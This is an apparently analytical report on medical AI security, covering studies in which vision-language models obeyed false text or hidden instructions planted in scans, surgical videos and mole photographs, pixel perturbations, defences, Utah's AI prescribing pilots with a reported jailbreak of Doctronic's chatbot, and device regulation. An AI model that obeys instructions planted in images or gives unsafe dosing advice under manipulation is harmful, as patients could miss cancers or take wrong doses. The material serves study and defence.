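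In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) added false status messages to videos of operations. Gemini 2.5 Pro occasionally output a warning that the message did not match the scene. It recognised bleeding in all ten unaltered clips that showed it, and 77% of the time when text on the screen said there was none. GPT-o4-mini-high's rate fell from 80% to 50%. Both models were far more accurate on the unaltered clips than the later models were on moles, and both were misled by the false text less often. The models and messages differed too much for this to prove that greater accuracy protects a model, but the calculation above also suggests that it does.

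### Hidden instructions and hidden noise

The results of an earlier experiment are harder to excuse as deference to an annotation. In 2024, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues gave vision language models images from 18 cancer patients, along with a planted instruction to report that the organ looked healthy (*Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, 2025). Three of the patients had melanoma, and the rest had tumours seen on scans, through endoscopes or under the microscope. The researchers placed the instruction in the user's message, in the image, or in an image sent just before it.

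| Share of cancers missed | No instruction | Hidden instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

When a model obeys an instruction written on a scan to call it healthy whatever it shows, the security failure is clearer than with a one-word label, because no honest colleague would write that instruction. Clusmann and colleagues also used a more useful baseline. They defined the attack success rate as the increase in missed cancers, which excludes cancers that the models would have missed anyway. But every patient had cancer, so the experiment measured only how often the instruction hid disease, and 18 cases are too few to compare kinds of image.

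The two Claude models missed fewer cancers when the text was faint. Claude 3 Opus missed 69% with conspicuous text and 14% with faint text, perhaps because it couldn't read the faint text. GPT-4o and Reka Core missed about as many either way. An attacker would have a reason to prefer faint text where it works, because someone looking at the picture might not notice it.

Vision–language models are also vulnerable to the older kind of attack, which changes pixels without adding legible text. In *When Background Matters* (April 2026), Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues described perturbations that alter only the background, not the diseased area. They computed these on publicly available image encoders and relied on the perturbations transferring to six other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attack tries to get the effect of a planted word without visible letters by making the background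 resemble, to the encoder, a picture with a false diagnosis written on it.

The background attack takes much more work than typing a word, and its success is hard to judge. Ghosh and colleagues had a language model grade how far each description had moved towards a plausible wrong diagnosis, then combined that grade with a measure of image quality. The resulting score can't be converted into a share of patients misdiagnosed or compared with the figures for planted words. In the study, the attack scored higher than five earlier methods on every model. Models that reason at length before answering resisted it better than most of the others.

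### How a word gets into the picture

A patient who sends a chatbot a photograph of her own mole has no reason to write a false diagnosis on the image. If she wants the chatbot to agree with her, she can type her opinion into the message. She might benefit from a false label if a clinic used a vision–language model to sort referrals, since writing "malignant" in the corner of the photograph could move her up the queue. Patients in Utah's AI prescribing pilots have a stronger reason to manipulate the conversation than someone asking a chatbot about a mole.

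An outside attacker needs a way to alter a photograph before it reaches the chatbot. Clusmann and colleagues suggest that a malicious browser extension could alter what a user submits, and that an outside imaging provider could alter pictures before a hospital receives them. A photo-editing app or a service that forwards pictures could do the same. Clusmann and colleagues list blackmailers, malicious insiders and hostile states as possible attackers. It is hard to see how any of them would profit from altering a picture of one stranger's mole, but an extension with many users could affect thousands of people with no extra effort.

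Accidents are more likely than any of these. Güler and colleagues mention diagnostic text left on screenshots of teaching material, labels that hospital software adds to exported pictures, and descriptive file names. Suppose the woman with the darkened mole first uses a skin app, which displays "benign" beside her photograph. She takes a screenshot and asks a chatbot for a second opinion. The chatbot may repeat the app's answer, and she will believe that two systems have examined the mole.

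Chatbots can also accept health records, such as test results and doctors' letters, along with a photograph. An old or mistaken diagnosis in one of these documents might outweigh the new picture, as the wrong clinical text outweighed the chest X-rays. The patient may never have read the document closely enough to notice the mistake.

Users can see a word planted on the picture if they look for it, but few would think to inspect the metadata, where the word worked just as well. The metadata result is the least well explained in the skin study. The researchers could not observe how the three services handled the files, so they don't know which fields reached the models or by what path. A company could find out for its own product by checking what its software passes to the model.

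### Taking the words out

Removing metadata before the model receives the file is easy and should stop attacks that rely on it. The service has to do this, since neither an attacker nor a hurried patient will. Doing so also removes some useful information, such as the date of the photograph, but the software could check the date and pass it on as a date instead of free text. If the service also verifies a hash or signature from the camera, it has to do so before removing the metadata.

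Words in the picture are harder to deal with. *Coupled or Independent?* (Paul, Shovo and colleagues, 2026) tested a text detector on ordinary skin photographs with false diagnoses written over the lesion. It caught 83% of the altered pictures and flagged 5% of the clean ones. If ten in 10,000 users sent a picture with a misleading word, the detector would catch about eight of those pictures and flag about 500 unaltered ones. That many false alarms would be tolerable if a flag led only to a question about the text or a request for another photograph, but too many to send to a dermatologist. The detector would also miss cues without words. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, adding a photo agency's logo to AI-generated pictures made GPT-5.4 accept up to 59% of those it had previously recognised as fake.

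Cropping the photograph to the lesion would remove a word in the corner, such as the one in the skin study, but can make errors more likely when the word lies across the lesion. Paul and colleagues built an assistant in which one component looked up similar skin photographs with known diagnoses, and a vision–language model considered those examples along with the picture itself. When the lookup component used the whole photograph, shrinking the image often left the text too small for that component to read. When it used a crop, the text stayed legible, and both components were wrong in 55% of cases, compared with 35% when the lookup used the whole photograph.

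When the only choices are cancer and not cancer, two wrong components always agree, so comparing their answers can't reveal these errors. The lookup also made the system more vulnerable. Under attack, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on cancers and on other lesions) was 38% for the model alone and 25% to 27% for the complete assistant. The models were small and openly available, so the figures may not apply to commercial chatbots, but two components that read the same false word are unlikely to be independent in any product.

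Clusmann and colleagues used a second copy of each model as a supervisor, telling it to look for malicious content in the image and correct the first answer. This failed for three of the four models. Reminding the model to behave ethically cut the success rate of attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8%, but had no reliable effect on the other three.

Asking models to reason step by step has given mixed results. When the skin model that diagnosed hidden lesions had to describe the visible features first, it declined to diagnose 72% of the masked images, up from 12%. In the surgical videos, step-by-step reasoning raised one model's accuracy under attack from 42% to 67% but lowered another's from 50% to 37%. Lee and colleagues found that reasoning made models easier to mislead in 42 of 48 comparisons, and some of the explanations cited the planted text as evidence. Reasoning helps if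 it makes the model examine the lesion, but it can hurt if the model uses it to build an argument from the planted text.

A more direct check would be to analyse each photograph twice, once as it arrived and once with the text covered and the metadata removed. If the diagnosis changed, the chatbot could tell the user that its answer depended on a word in the picture and ask where the word came from. This would preserve honest annotations, which a filter would remove. It would also cause false alarms, because the three models contradicted themselves on 15% to 25% of lesions even without a planted word. A company would have to make its chatbot's readings of clean photographs more consistent before the check could be much use.

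## Utah's AI prescribing pilots

In Utah, two companies are testing software that can turn a patient's answers and photographs into a prescription, whereas a chatbot gives an answer that the user decides what to do about. Doctronic, a New York telehealth company, renews prescriptions that a patient already has, and Nolla Health writes first prescriptions for acne. A physician approves each company's earliest prescriptions before they reach a pharmacy, but the plans for both pilots loosen that review in stages.

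Utah normally lets only licensed professionals prescribe. The two companies work under regulatory mitigation agreements, which are temporary contracts with the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and its licensing division. The division promises not to enforce certain rules as long as the company follows an agreed safety plan. Utah can waive only its own rules, and federal law technically doesn't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, according to KUER's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), an Associated Press report from July. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, but this is weaker than an approval because the agency could change its mind. Federal device law raises separate questions.

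### Doctronic's renewals

The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the terms of Doctronic's pilot. Despite its title, the parties signed it in October 2025. Doctronic's software can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if the drug is on an attached list of about 190. Most of these drugs treat common long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. The software may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances, which are drugs such as opioids that the law restricts because people misuse them.

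A patient first creates an account and verifies her identity through an outside service that meets a federal standard for remote checks. Doctronic expected to use either CLEAR or ID.me, the service that fraudsters targeted during the pandemic. She then photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug, dose and patient name from the photo and compares the name with her verified identity. It also queries Surescripts, a national network that holds pharmacies' dispensing records. If those records include a more recent prescription with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a physician.

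The patient then answers questions about what the drug is for, whether it works, and whether she has had side effects, new illnesses or allergies. The questions also cover her other medicines and any laboratory tests she should have had. The software applies clinical guidelines to her answers and sends the case to a physician if any information conflicts or falls outside the guidelines. Otherwise it sends the renewal to the pharmacy with a label showing that it came from an AI. A pharmacist who has doubts can refer the renewal to a Doctronic physician.

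In Doctronic's pilot, a physician reviews every prescription renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes out. For the next 1,000 patients, a physician reviews every renewal after it goes out. From then on, physicians check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), Doctronic must also demonstrate consistent safety before moving beyond the first 250 patients.

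The agreement also requires Doctronic to keep test systems separate from live ones and to verify that nobody has altered its software. The company promises to encrypt patients' data and log every decision. These measures protect against an intruder who wants to change the model, but not against a patient who gives it false answers.

### Nolla's acne prescriptions

Nolla's one-year pilot began on 5 October 2026 and covers mild to moderate acne. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, patients provide basic health information, including family history, and upload photographs of their face in different lighting. The AI analyses the photographs, maps the skin and recommends a treatment. Patients check in every week, and those who don't improve go to a clinician. The AI handles only topical treatments, and clinicians decide everything else.

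Physicians review the recommendations for the first 100 patients before any prescription goes to a pharmacy. In the next stage, physicians review prescriptions after they are issued. Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that this stage would cover about 500 more patients, but Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that it ends with the 500th patient. After that, physicians check a weekly sample.

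Nolla's contract with the state, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, contains much the same cybersecurity duties as Doctronic's and leaves the clinical safeguards to an attached proposal. KSL's account does not mention an identity check or a test of whether the photographs are genuine, so it is unclear whether Nolla uses either.

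| | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI prescribes | Renewals of about 190 drugs | First prescriptions of skin treatments for acne |
| What the patient supplies | Proof of identity, photograph of the label or bottle, interview answers | Health information, photographs of the face, weekly check-ins |
| Outside record | Pharmacy dispensing record | None reported |
| Physician review before issue | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
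| Physician review after issue | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 to 500 patients |
| Review after that | 5–10% of renewals each month | A weekly sample |

### The Mindgard dispute

In March 2026, Mindgard, a London company that tests the security of AI systems, reported that Doctronic's public chatbot could be manipulated into giving unsafe dosing advice. Doctronic and the state replied that the Utah pilot uses a separate system with tighter limits. In MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot*, Doctronic's co-chief executive Matt Pavelle said that the Utah system identifies medicines from the patient's records, can renew only medicines already prescribed, and checks doses against external clinical databases. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, said his company could neither prove nor disprove that a separate version existed.

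Both companies have a commercial interest in the answer; Mindgard sells tools for finding such weaknesses. The signed agreement supports much of Pavelle's account. It set out the drug list and the dispensing check in October 2025, three months before Mindgard ran its tests. But it doesn't mention an external dose database, and "medical records" is too broad a term for a pharmacy's dispensing history. The agreement also can't show that the software does what the company promised.

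Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* raises the more limited concern that a malicious user could influence a refill recommendation or a medical summary within a single session. Pavelle replied that Doctronic excludes controlled substances whatever appears in a conversation. This addresses the most alarming possibility, but not the risk of a bad recommendation about a drug it can refill.

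The state's own assessment leaves the same gap. In an update about three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledged on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that an outside security test had found potential vulnerabilities "under adversarial usage". The Office concluded that the pilot's safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users. This is reassuring about ordinary patients but offers little assurance about the people Mindgard had in mind, who would be trying to deceive the system. An independent team could settle the matter by testing the pilot system itself. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Commerce News & Announcements* page reported partnerships with third-party evaluators in October 2026, and those evaluators would be well placed to run the test.

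### What a model can say and what it can do

A language model produces text, and the software around it determines whether that text has any effect. If Doctronic's system works as Pavelle described, a renewal goes out without a physician only when four conditions hold:

renewal = drug on the list AND prescription in the record AND dose unchanged AND no concern in the interview

If someone persuades the model to recommend a large dose of an opioid, the request fails at the first condition because the drug isn't on the list, and nothing the user types can add it. A double dose of a blood-pressure tablet fails at the third condition. In both cases, the user sees an alarming recommendation on the screen, but no pharmacy receives a prescription. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends this kind of limit for systems exposed to prompt injection.

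Only the fourth condition depends on the conversation. A patient who misleads the model can get a drug she should have stopped taking, although only one she already takes and only at the same dose. This is far less dangerous than a new opioid prescription, but it can still be serious because the list includes blood thinners and flecainide, a drug for irregular heart rhythms.

The limits hold only if ordinary program code enforces them. If the developer merely instructs the model to stay within the drug list, anyone who can get the model to ignore its instructions can get past the list. Pavelle said it was "absolutely impossible" for the chatbot to change the code. The agreement assigns most of the checks to "Doctronic's AI" without specifying which run outside the language model. The state could ask for that detail without making the company publish it.

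Unsafe advice can also cause harm without a prescription, because a patient may already have the tablets and take two instead of one. However, Pavelle said that Mindgard's session had no effect on other users. If so, the person who sees the unsafe advice is usually the one who deliberately elicited it.

### A false medication history

The Doctronic pilot excludes controlled substances, which keeps out the people with the strongest motive to lie. Pavelle doubted that there was "a large black market for statins", which lower cholesterol. The exclusion isn't quite complete. The list attached to the agreement includes a headache medicine containing butalbital, a barbiturate that can cause dependence, although the Office's page says the AI will not handle "controlled or addictive substances".

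Most patients who mislead the software will probably have ordinary reasons. They may want to avoid an appointment, a fee or a blood test, or to keep taking a drug that a doctor might stop.

Suppose a man takes 5 mg of amlodipine for his blood pressure and tells Doctronic that his doctor has raised the dose to 10 mg. He would pass the identity check, but his bottle would show 5 mg. He could edit the photograph of the bottle, but the dispensing record would still show 5 mg, and the conflict would send his case to a physician. Even if the software missed the conflict, it has no authority to raise a dose.

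An invented prescription should fail at the same point. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the software checks a national pharmacy database to verify that the patient has a valid prescription. The agreement covers cases where the database shows a newer prescription, but not cases where it shows none. Presumably a missing prescription also counts as conflicting information, and the request goes to a physician.

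Withholding information is much easier. Suppose a woman who takes apixaban, a blood thinner, has noticed unusual bruises and started taking supermarket ibuprofen, which raises her risk of bleeding. She mentions neither because she is afraid the renewal will be refused. None of Doctronic's checks would stop it. Her identity, label, prescription and dose are all genuine, and the ibuprofen isn't in the dispensing record because no pharmacist dispensed it. Her answers in the interview raise no concern, and a physician who reviewed the case would read the same incomplete answers.

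Checking records can catch a patient who claims a prescription she never had, but not one who hides a symptom, such as bruising, that nobody recorded. A doctor on a video call might also miss the bruises, but could ask to see her arms.

A false history would be harder to catch at Nolla, because no report mentions an outside record to compare it with. A patient who hid an allergy would probably get the cream. A reviewing physician might notice inconsistent answers but could not discover an allergy the patient left out. The main protection is that the AI can prescribe only skin treatments, so the most likely harm is a bad skin reaction.

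### A misleading photograph

Doctronic's photograph of the bottle is weak evidence by itself, since anyone can edit a picture, and words planted in an image can mislead a model that reads it. The dispensing record is the main safeguard, because an altered label with a different drug or a higher dose would conflict with it, just as the false claim about amlodipine would.

Nolla relies on photographs much more heavily. A user with mild acne who wants a stronger cream could upload pictures of a friend whose skin is worse. Asking for different lighting makes the pictures harder to edit convincingly, but it does not hinder someone who photographs the friend several times. If the user is among the first 100 patients, a physician sees the recommendation before it takes effect, but has no reason to object because the pictures show a real face with real acne.

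Comparing the face with a verified identity document would expose the swap. If Nolla doesn't do this, the weekly check-ins might reveal the swap, provided they include photographs and someone notices that the face has changed. Otherwise, the user would get a prescription using the friend's pictures. As with the hidden allergy, the restriction to skin treatments limits the harm, and a user who wanted acne tablets would have to convince a clinician.

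An honest patient can also send a misleading photograph, and this probably happens more often. Make-up or poor light may hide signs of a different skin disease, and the AI may treat it as acne. The different lighting helps in these cases because the patient isn't trying to defeat it. The check-ins also help, since a patient whose treatment isn't working should eventually reach a clinician.

### What physician review adds

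Physician review is better at correcting the AI's mistakes, such as a missed drug interaction or a misread guideline, than at detecting deception by patients. The apixaban and friend's-face examples would also get past a careful physician, because the evidence the physician sees is false.

Physicians may also follow the software when they shouldn't. In an October 2026 trial of 225 physicians, the rate of harmful decisions rose from 2% to 49% when they used an assistant set to mislead them. A patient who deceives one of Utah's systems can get a confident recommendation that is just as wrong, though nobody has suggested that the systems themselves are set to mislead. Physicians would be less likely to follow a bad recommendation if they read the patient's answers and dispensing record and formed a view before seeing it.

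MedCity News points out that the reviewing physicians are Doctronic employees. One of them, Thomas Savage, said that he and his colleagues were closely reviewing the output of every patient interaction. These physicians know the system well, but their employer benefits if the pilot advances.

One of the main measures of progress is how often the physicians and the AI agree. High agreement could mean that the AI is good or that the physicians are deferring to it. Doctronic could distinguish the two by hiding the AI's recommendation from physicians in some cases, or by inserting test cases with known errors and counting how many of the errors the physicians catch.

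The early stages are also small. If Doctronic's first 250 patients came to no harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 1.2% (the standard 95% upper limit, estimated as 3 divided by the number of patients). Deliberate deception is even harder to study this way. If one patient in 1,000 tried to deceive the system, the chance of finding at least one among the first 250 would be about 22% (1 − 0.999²⁵⁰). This stage can show how the system handles ordinary requests, but testing its resistance to deception requires recruiting people to try to deceive it.

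Sampling has a similar limitation, because a monthly check of 5% to 10% of renewals has a 90% to 95% chance of missing any particular false one. By the time a physician finds it, the patient may have a 90-day supply at home. Sampling is more useful for estimating the rate of a common error. If 2% of 10,000 renewals were wrong, a 5% sample of 500 should contain about ten of them.

Utah's own proposed law would not count such checks as meaningful review. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft that the Office posted on 24 November for the 2027 legislative session. The draft would require a licensed provider to evaluate each output for the specific patient before the patient receives it, with the authority to change or reject it. It excludes checking only a sample, checking after the patient has received the output, and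 review by a clinician who has too many cases, too little time or too little information.

By that standard, only the first stage of each pilot can qualify, and only if the physicians have enough time and information. The later stages would remain legal, because the draft allows systems that act before review to operate under mitigation agreements. The draft would treat whoever controls such a system as a health care provider, so patients could sue them for malpractice, and no agreement could waive that liability.

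Fear of lawsuits may influence reviewers as well. Nonalgorithmic cites a study in which 652 adults read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. When the story didn't mention AI, 56.3% sided with the patient. When an AI had flagged the bleed, 72.9% did, but the share fell to 48.8% when participants learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms. Although the study concerned scans rather than prescriptions, it suggests that physicians take a legal risk when they overrule an AI's warning, and that publishing the AI's error rate could reduce that risk.

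### The medical board's objection

In a letter on 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately. The board argued that every refill requires a clinical reassessment, and that patients who keep renewing without one may spend months or years on outdated treatment. It also complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live.

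The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day, saying that several medical professionals had vetted the pilot before launch and that a physician was still approving every renewal. It noted that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter and objected that they had done so outside a public meeting. Doctronic's statement in Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic* also stressed that physicians oversaw every prescription in the first phase.

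That was a fair reason not to stop the pilot in April, but it doesn't address the board's main objection. That objection applies most strongly to the later phases, when the software would renew prescriptions before a physician reviewed them. The state invited the board to review the pilot's data and comment on future proposals. In October, the Office's director, Zach Boyd, told KSL that members of the board had helped develop Nolla's pilot.

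### The May memorandum

Two weeks after that exchange, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether Doctronic should have to see a patient's full health record. Its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) notes that a dispensing record lacks information such as laboratory results, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses and doctors' notes. For example, a doctor may have told a patient to stop a drug, but the prescription still looks active at the pharmacy.

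The Office argued that human prescribers often lack this information too. Telehealth doctors routinely renew prescriptions for patients they have never met, and Utah's pharmacists can give emergency refills without a doctor's approval. The Office conceded that a pharmacist may know the patient, that an emergency doctor can examine them, and that missing information matters most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot treats.

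The memorandum considered three options: requiring the health record or a free telehealth appointment, encouraging patients to accept one of them, or changing nothing. It recommended encouraging patients and having Doctronic record why any declined. A requirement might exclude people without a regular doctor, who by one estimate make up 22.1% of Utah adults. The memorandum also cites an estimate that missed medication causes about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States.

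This is a reasonable compromise for honest patients, but it does little about dishonest ones. A patient with something to hide can decline both options and cite privacy, even though the health record would be most useful in that patient's case.

The Office also relied on an overly favourable description of the drug list, arguing that it already excluded the drugs for which a full record matters most, including those that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the memorandum itself names metformin and statins, both on the list, as drugs for which laboratory results are relevant. It also proposes removing flecainide from the list and requiring current laboratory results for apixaban and two other anticlotting drugs.

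Those proposals would do more against deception than the general recommendation. For apixaban, Doctronic would have to ask about bleeding and drugs such as ibuprofen before each refill, and refer any "yes" answer to a physician. The woman who hid her bruises could lie again, but the Office also wanted a physician visit at about 90 days and a physician's review twice a year after that. A visit and a blood test don't depend on her honesty, so they might reveal the problem.

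The memorandum also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped claims at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot. Nolla's later agreement forbids the company from using its terms to limit its liability for harm. Such rules give a company a financial reason to look for patients who have misled its software.

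### Early results and the position in December 2026

The only official results for Doctronic come from the Office's update after about three months. By then, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Where the AI and the physicians disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk to the patient as none, minor, or minor to moderate. The Office had no robust evidence of benefits yet, only anecdotes about round-the-clock access, more languages and more thorough medical histories.

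The update gives neither the number of patients nor the number of disagreements, so nobody can calculate an error rate. The absence of serious incidents is weak evidence about the AI, because a physician had approved every renewal. The disagreements are more informative because they show what the software would have done alone, but Doctronic itself rated their risk.

Tanner (2026) reported in *States split on regulating AI in medicine* on 4 November that the pilot was still in its initial phase, with a licensed practitioner authorising every request. It is unclear whether this is because few patients have used it or because the state wants more evidence before moving on. The original agreement ran for 12 months from October 2025 and allowed one extension of up to a year. Nonalgorithmic described the pilot as still running on 1 December, so the state has presumably extended it.

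Nolla's pilot was two months old in early December. Utah has meanwhile widened the programme. Legion Health's pilot, which the Utah Department of Commerce describes as a controlled 12-month test, covers renewals of maintenance drugs for mental illness. Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*, reported three new pilots in October that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review. The state also signed agreements with University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). Hospital systems like these may already hold a patient's laboratory results and doctors' notes, which would make it easier to check what the patient reports.

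## What American and European device rules require

Utah's waivers cover only the state's own rules. Medical device laws in the United States and the European Union apply to software according to what its maker intends it to do, so the makers of two programs that run the same model on the same photograph of a mole can have very different legal duties.

### When software counts as a medical device

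The US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act counts software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), the Medical Device Regulation or MDR, uses a similar test that also covers monitoring, prediction and prognosis. An app sold to check moles for cancer meets both definitions, but one that only stores dated photographs for the user to show a doctor probably meets neither.

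The MDR sorts devices into classes by risk. Software that supplies information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment belongs to Class IIa or higher, depending on how much harm a wrong decision could do. From Class IIa upwards, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess the device before its maker can attach the CE mark, the sign that a product meets EU requirements. Makers of most Class I devices assess their own products. The developer of SkiniveMD, one of the three apps that Oda and Takemoto tested, describes it as meeting the Class I rules. That classification is hard to reconcile with an app that assesses cancer risk, unless the app relies on the transitional arrangements for older devices, which run until the end of 2028.

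### Wellness products, decision support and chatbots

Both laws exclude software that promotes a healthy lifestyle without addressing disease. On 6 January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on such wellness products. According to the National Law Review, the agency will not focus its oversight on products that measure blood glucose, blood pressure or oxygen saturation if they meet certain criteria. Faegre Drinker's *Key Updates in FDA's 2026 General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) advises makers to keep specific diseases out of their claims and labels. JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* adds that time-critical use or reliance on unvalidated data can bring a product back under FDA oversight.

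A watch that displays blood pressure for general fitness may not need FDA review, but one that reports atrial fibrillation does. Data from unreviewed products can still reach reviewed ones. For example, the insulin app d-Nav accepts glucose readings that patients type in, so a reading from a wellness device that no regulator has examined could influence a dose.

American law also excludes some clinical decision support software, which helps with decisions about a patient's care. To qualify, the software must advise a health professional and let that person independently check the basis for its advice. It must not analyse medical images or signals from a sensor. Mole checkers and heart-rhythm detectors therefore do not qualify, but a program that suggests diagnoses from a doctor's notes can. The FDA may never review such a program, even though false statements planted in a referral letter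 could mislead it. The MDR has no equivalent exclusion.

The FDA revised its decision-support guidance on the same day. Akin's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* (2026) reports that the agency will not enforce device rules against certain prediction software, and that it withdrew separate guidance on the clinical evaluation of software devices. Lawyers disagree about the scale of the change. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call the revisions more than minor and find it unusual that the FDA did not seek public comment. Honigman's *FDA's Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* describes some added flexibility but no wholesale revision. The statutory exclusions did not change, which supports Honigman's reading, but for a company the FDA decides not to pursue, the practical effect is close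 to an exemption.

General chatbots mostly fall outside device rules because of their stated purpose. A company that offers a chatbot for any kind of question, and tells users not to rely on it for diagnosis, can argue that it did not intend a medical use, even if it knows that people upload pictures of moles. The MDR's preamble similarly excludes general-purpose software, even when people use it in health care. Regulators can also consider advertising and design, so a disclaimer alone does not determine whether a chatbot is a device. A chatbot with a section for medical records is harder to classify than one that accepts any picture.

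According to Gonzalez and Newberger, neither of the January guidances specifically mentions AI, so a chatbot's maker has to work out from the general tests how the rules apply. The law firm Foley & Lardner, however, described the guidances as addressing AI "chatbots".

### Cybersecurity duties in the United States

Section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cyberattack. The FDA broadly interprets what counts as able to connect, so a mole checker that stores its model on the phone is probably still covered. When the maker applies for authorisation, it must submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after release, including a way for outsiders to report them. It must have processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure, and it must provide security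 updates. It must also list the product's software components, including open-source ones.

These duties apply to applications made since March 2023, so they cover an older device only if its maker changes it enough to need a new application. They are meant to prevent flaws like the one in the Contec CMS8000, a monitor that accepted replacement programs without checking them.

In its premarket cybersecurity guidance, the FDA asks device makers to produce a threat model, assess the risks and test the defences, including through penetration testing, in which specialists try to break in. It advises makers to judge a weakness by how easily someone could exploit it, because past incidents are a poor guide to the likelihood of an attack. This approach suits adversarial examples, which are not known to have been used against patients.

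A mole-checking app could meet all these expectations and still be easy to fool. Even if its maker encrypted every connection and patched every component, a photograph with a computed perturbation would arrive as an ordinary image file from a legitimate user. Penetration testers would look for such images only if the threat model included them.

### The FDA's draft on AI

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft guidance from January 2025, deals with models more directly. The 67-page document covers a product's whole life, from development to monitoring after sale (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*).

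The draft's cybersecurity section lists data poisoning, inputs altered to cause wrong outputs, attempts to copy a model or infer details about it, data leaks, and the deliberate introduction of bias. Under the draft, makers should explain why their security tests suit the risks to their particular model. The tests it mentions include penetration testing and fuzz testing, in which testers feed a program malformed data to see how it responds.

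Fuzz testing can find crashes but is poorly suited to finding adversarial examples, because a perturbed photograph is still a valid input. Random changes to the pixels usually have little effect, as Bortsova and colleagues showed when they shuffled their perturbations. A tester has to search for harmful changes, and the draft does not prescribe a search method or set a maximum acceptable success rate for attacks.

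The draft is not binding, and a final version would not be either, because FDA guidance describes the agency's current thinking but creates no legally enforceable duties (Greenberg Traurig, *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents*). An FDA planning list puts the final version on its "B-list", behind A-list topics. Chen (2026), in *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance*, still called the document a draft on 2 May 2026, and it is unclear whether the FDA has finalised or replaced it since. The January guidances did not replace it, because they cover which products the agency oversees, while the draft covers what makers of AI devices should submit.

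### Article 15 of the AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which the EU's legal database, EUR-Lex, lists as in force, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, makers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pretrained components, and adversarial examples. They must also state the system's accuracy in its instructions. If a system keeps learning after release, they must guard against its biased outputs distorting later training, which could happen when a company uses a model's answers to label its users' photographs.

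The article addresses attacks by outsiders more directly than attacks by users. It requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties", but the person best placed to deceive a phone app is often its authorised user. The passage on adversarial examples does not specify who makes them, so a regulator could also apply it to patients. The Act's separate rule on risk management covers deception by patients more clearly, because it requires manufacturers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse.

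Article 15 also describes adversarial examples as inputs designed to cause a model to make a mistake. Fake pulses and tumours inserted into scans don't fit that wording well, because the model interprets them correctly, though the general cybersecurity duty might cover both. Neither regime expressly requires hashing data at capture, which Finlayson and colleagues proposed in 2019.

The AI Act adds to the MDR, which already requires makers to manage information security and foreseeable misuse, and to consider the light and noise in which people will use mobile software. An AI system that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, counts as high-risk if the device needs assessment by a notified body. The notified body then checks the AI Act's requirements as part of the device assessment. Taylor Wessing notes that only a narrow group of self-certified devices, such as certain Class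 I devices, may fall outside the high-risk category. If SkiniveMD truly belongs in Class I, it could avoid both assessment by a notified body and Article 15 of the AI Act.

### When Article 15 will reach medical devices

Article 15 of the AI Act does not yet apply to medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, moved the date for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Its preamble attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

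Some products may remain exempt after the August 2028 deadline. A company that puts at least one unit of an AI system on the EU market before then can keep selling the same model under the old rules until it significantly changes the design. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) confirms that such a change triggers the full requirements, including the conformity assessment. This gives makers a reason to release products before the deadline and avoid redesigning them, even when a new design would resist attacks better. The amendment does not specify whether retraining a skin model on new photographs counts as a significant change.

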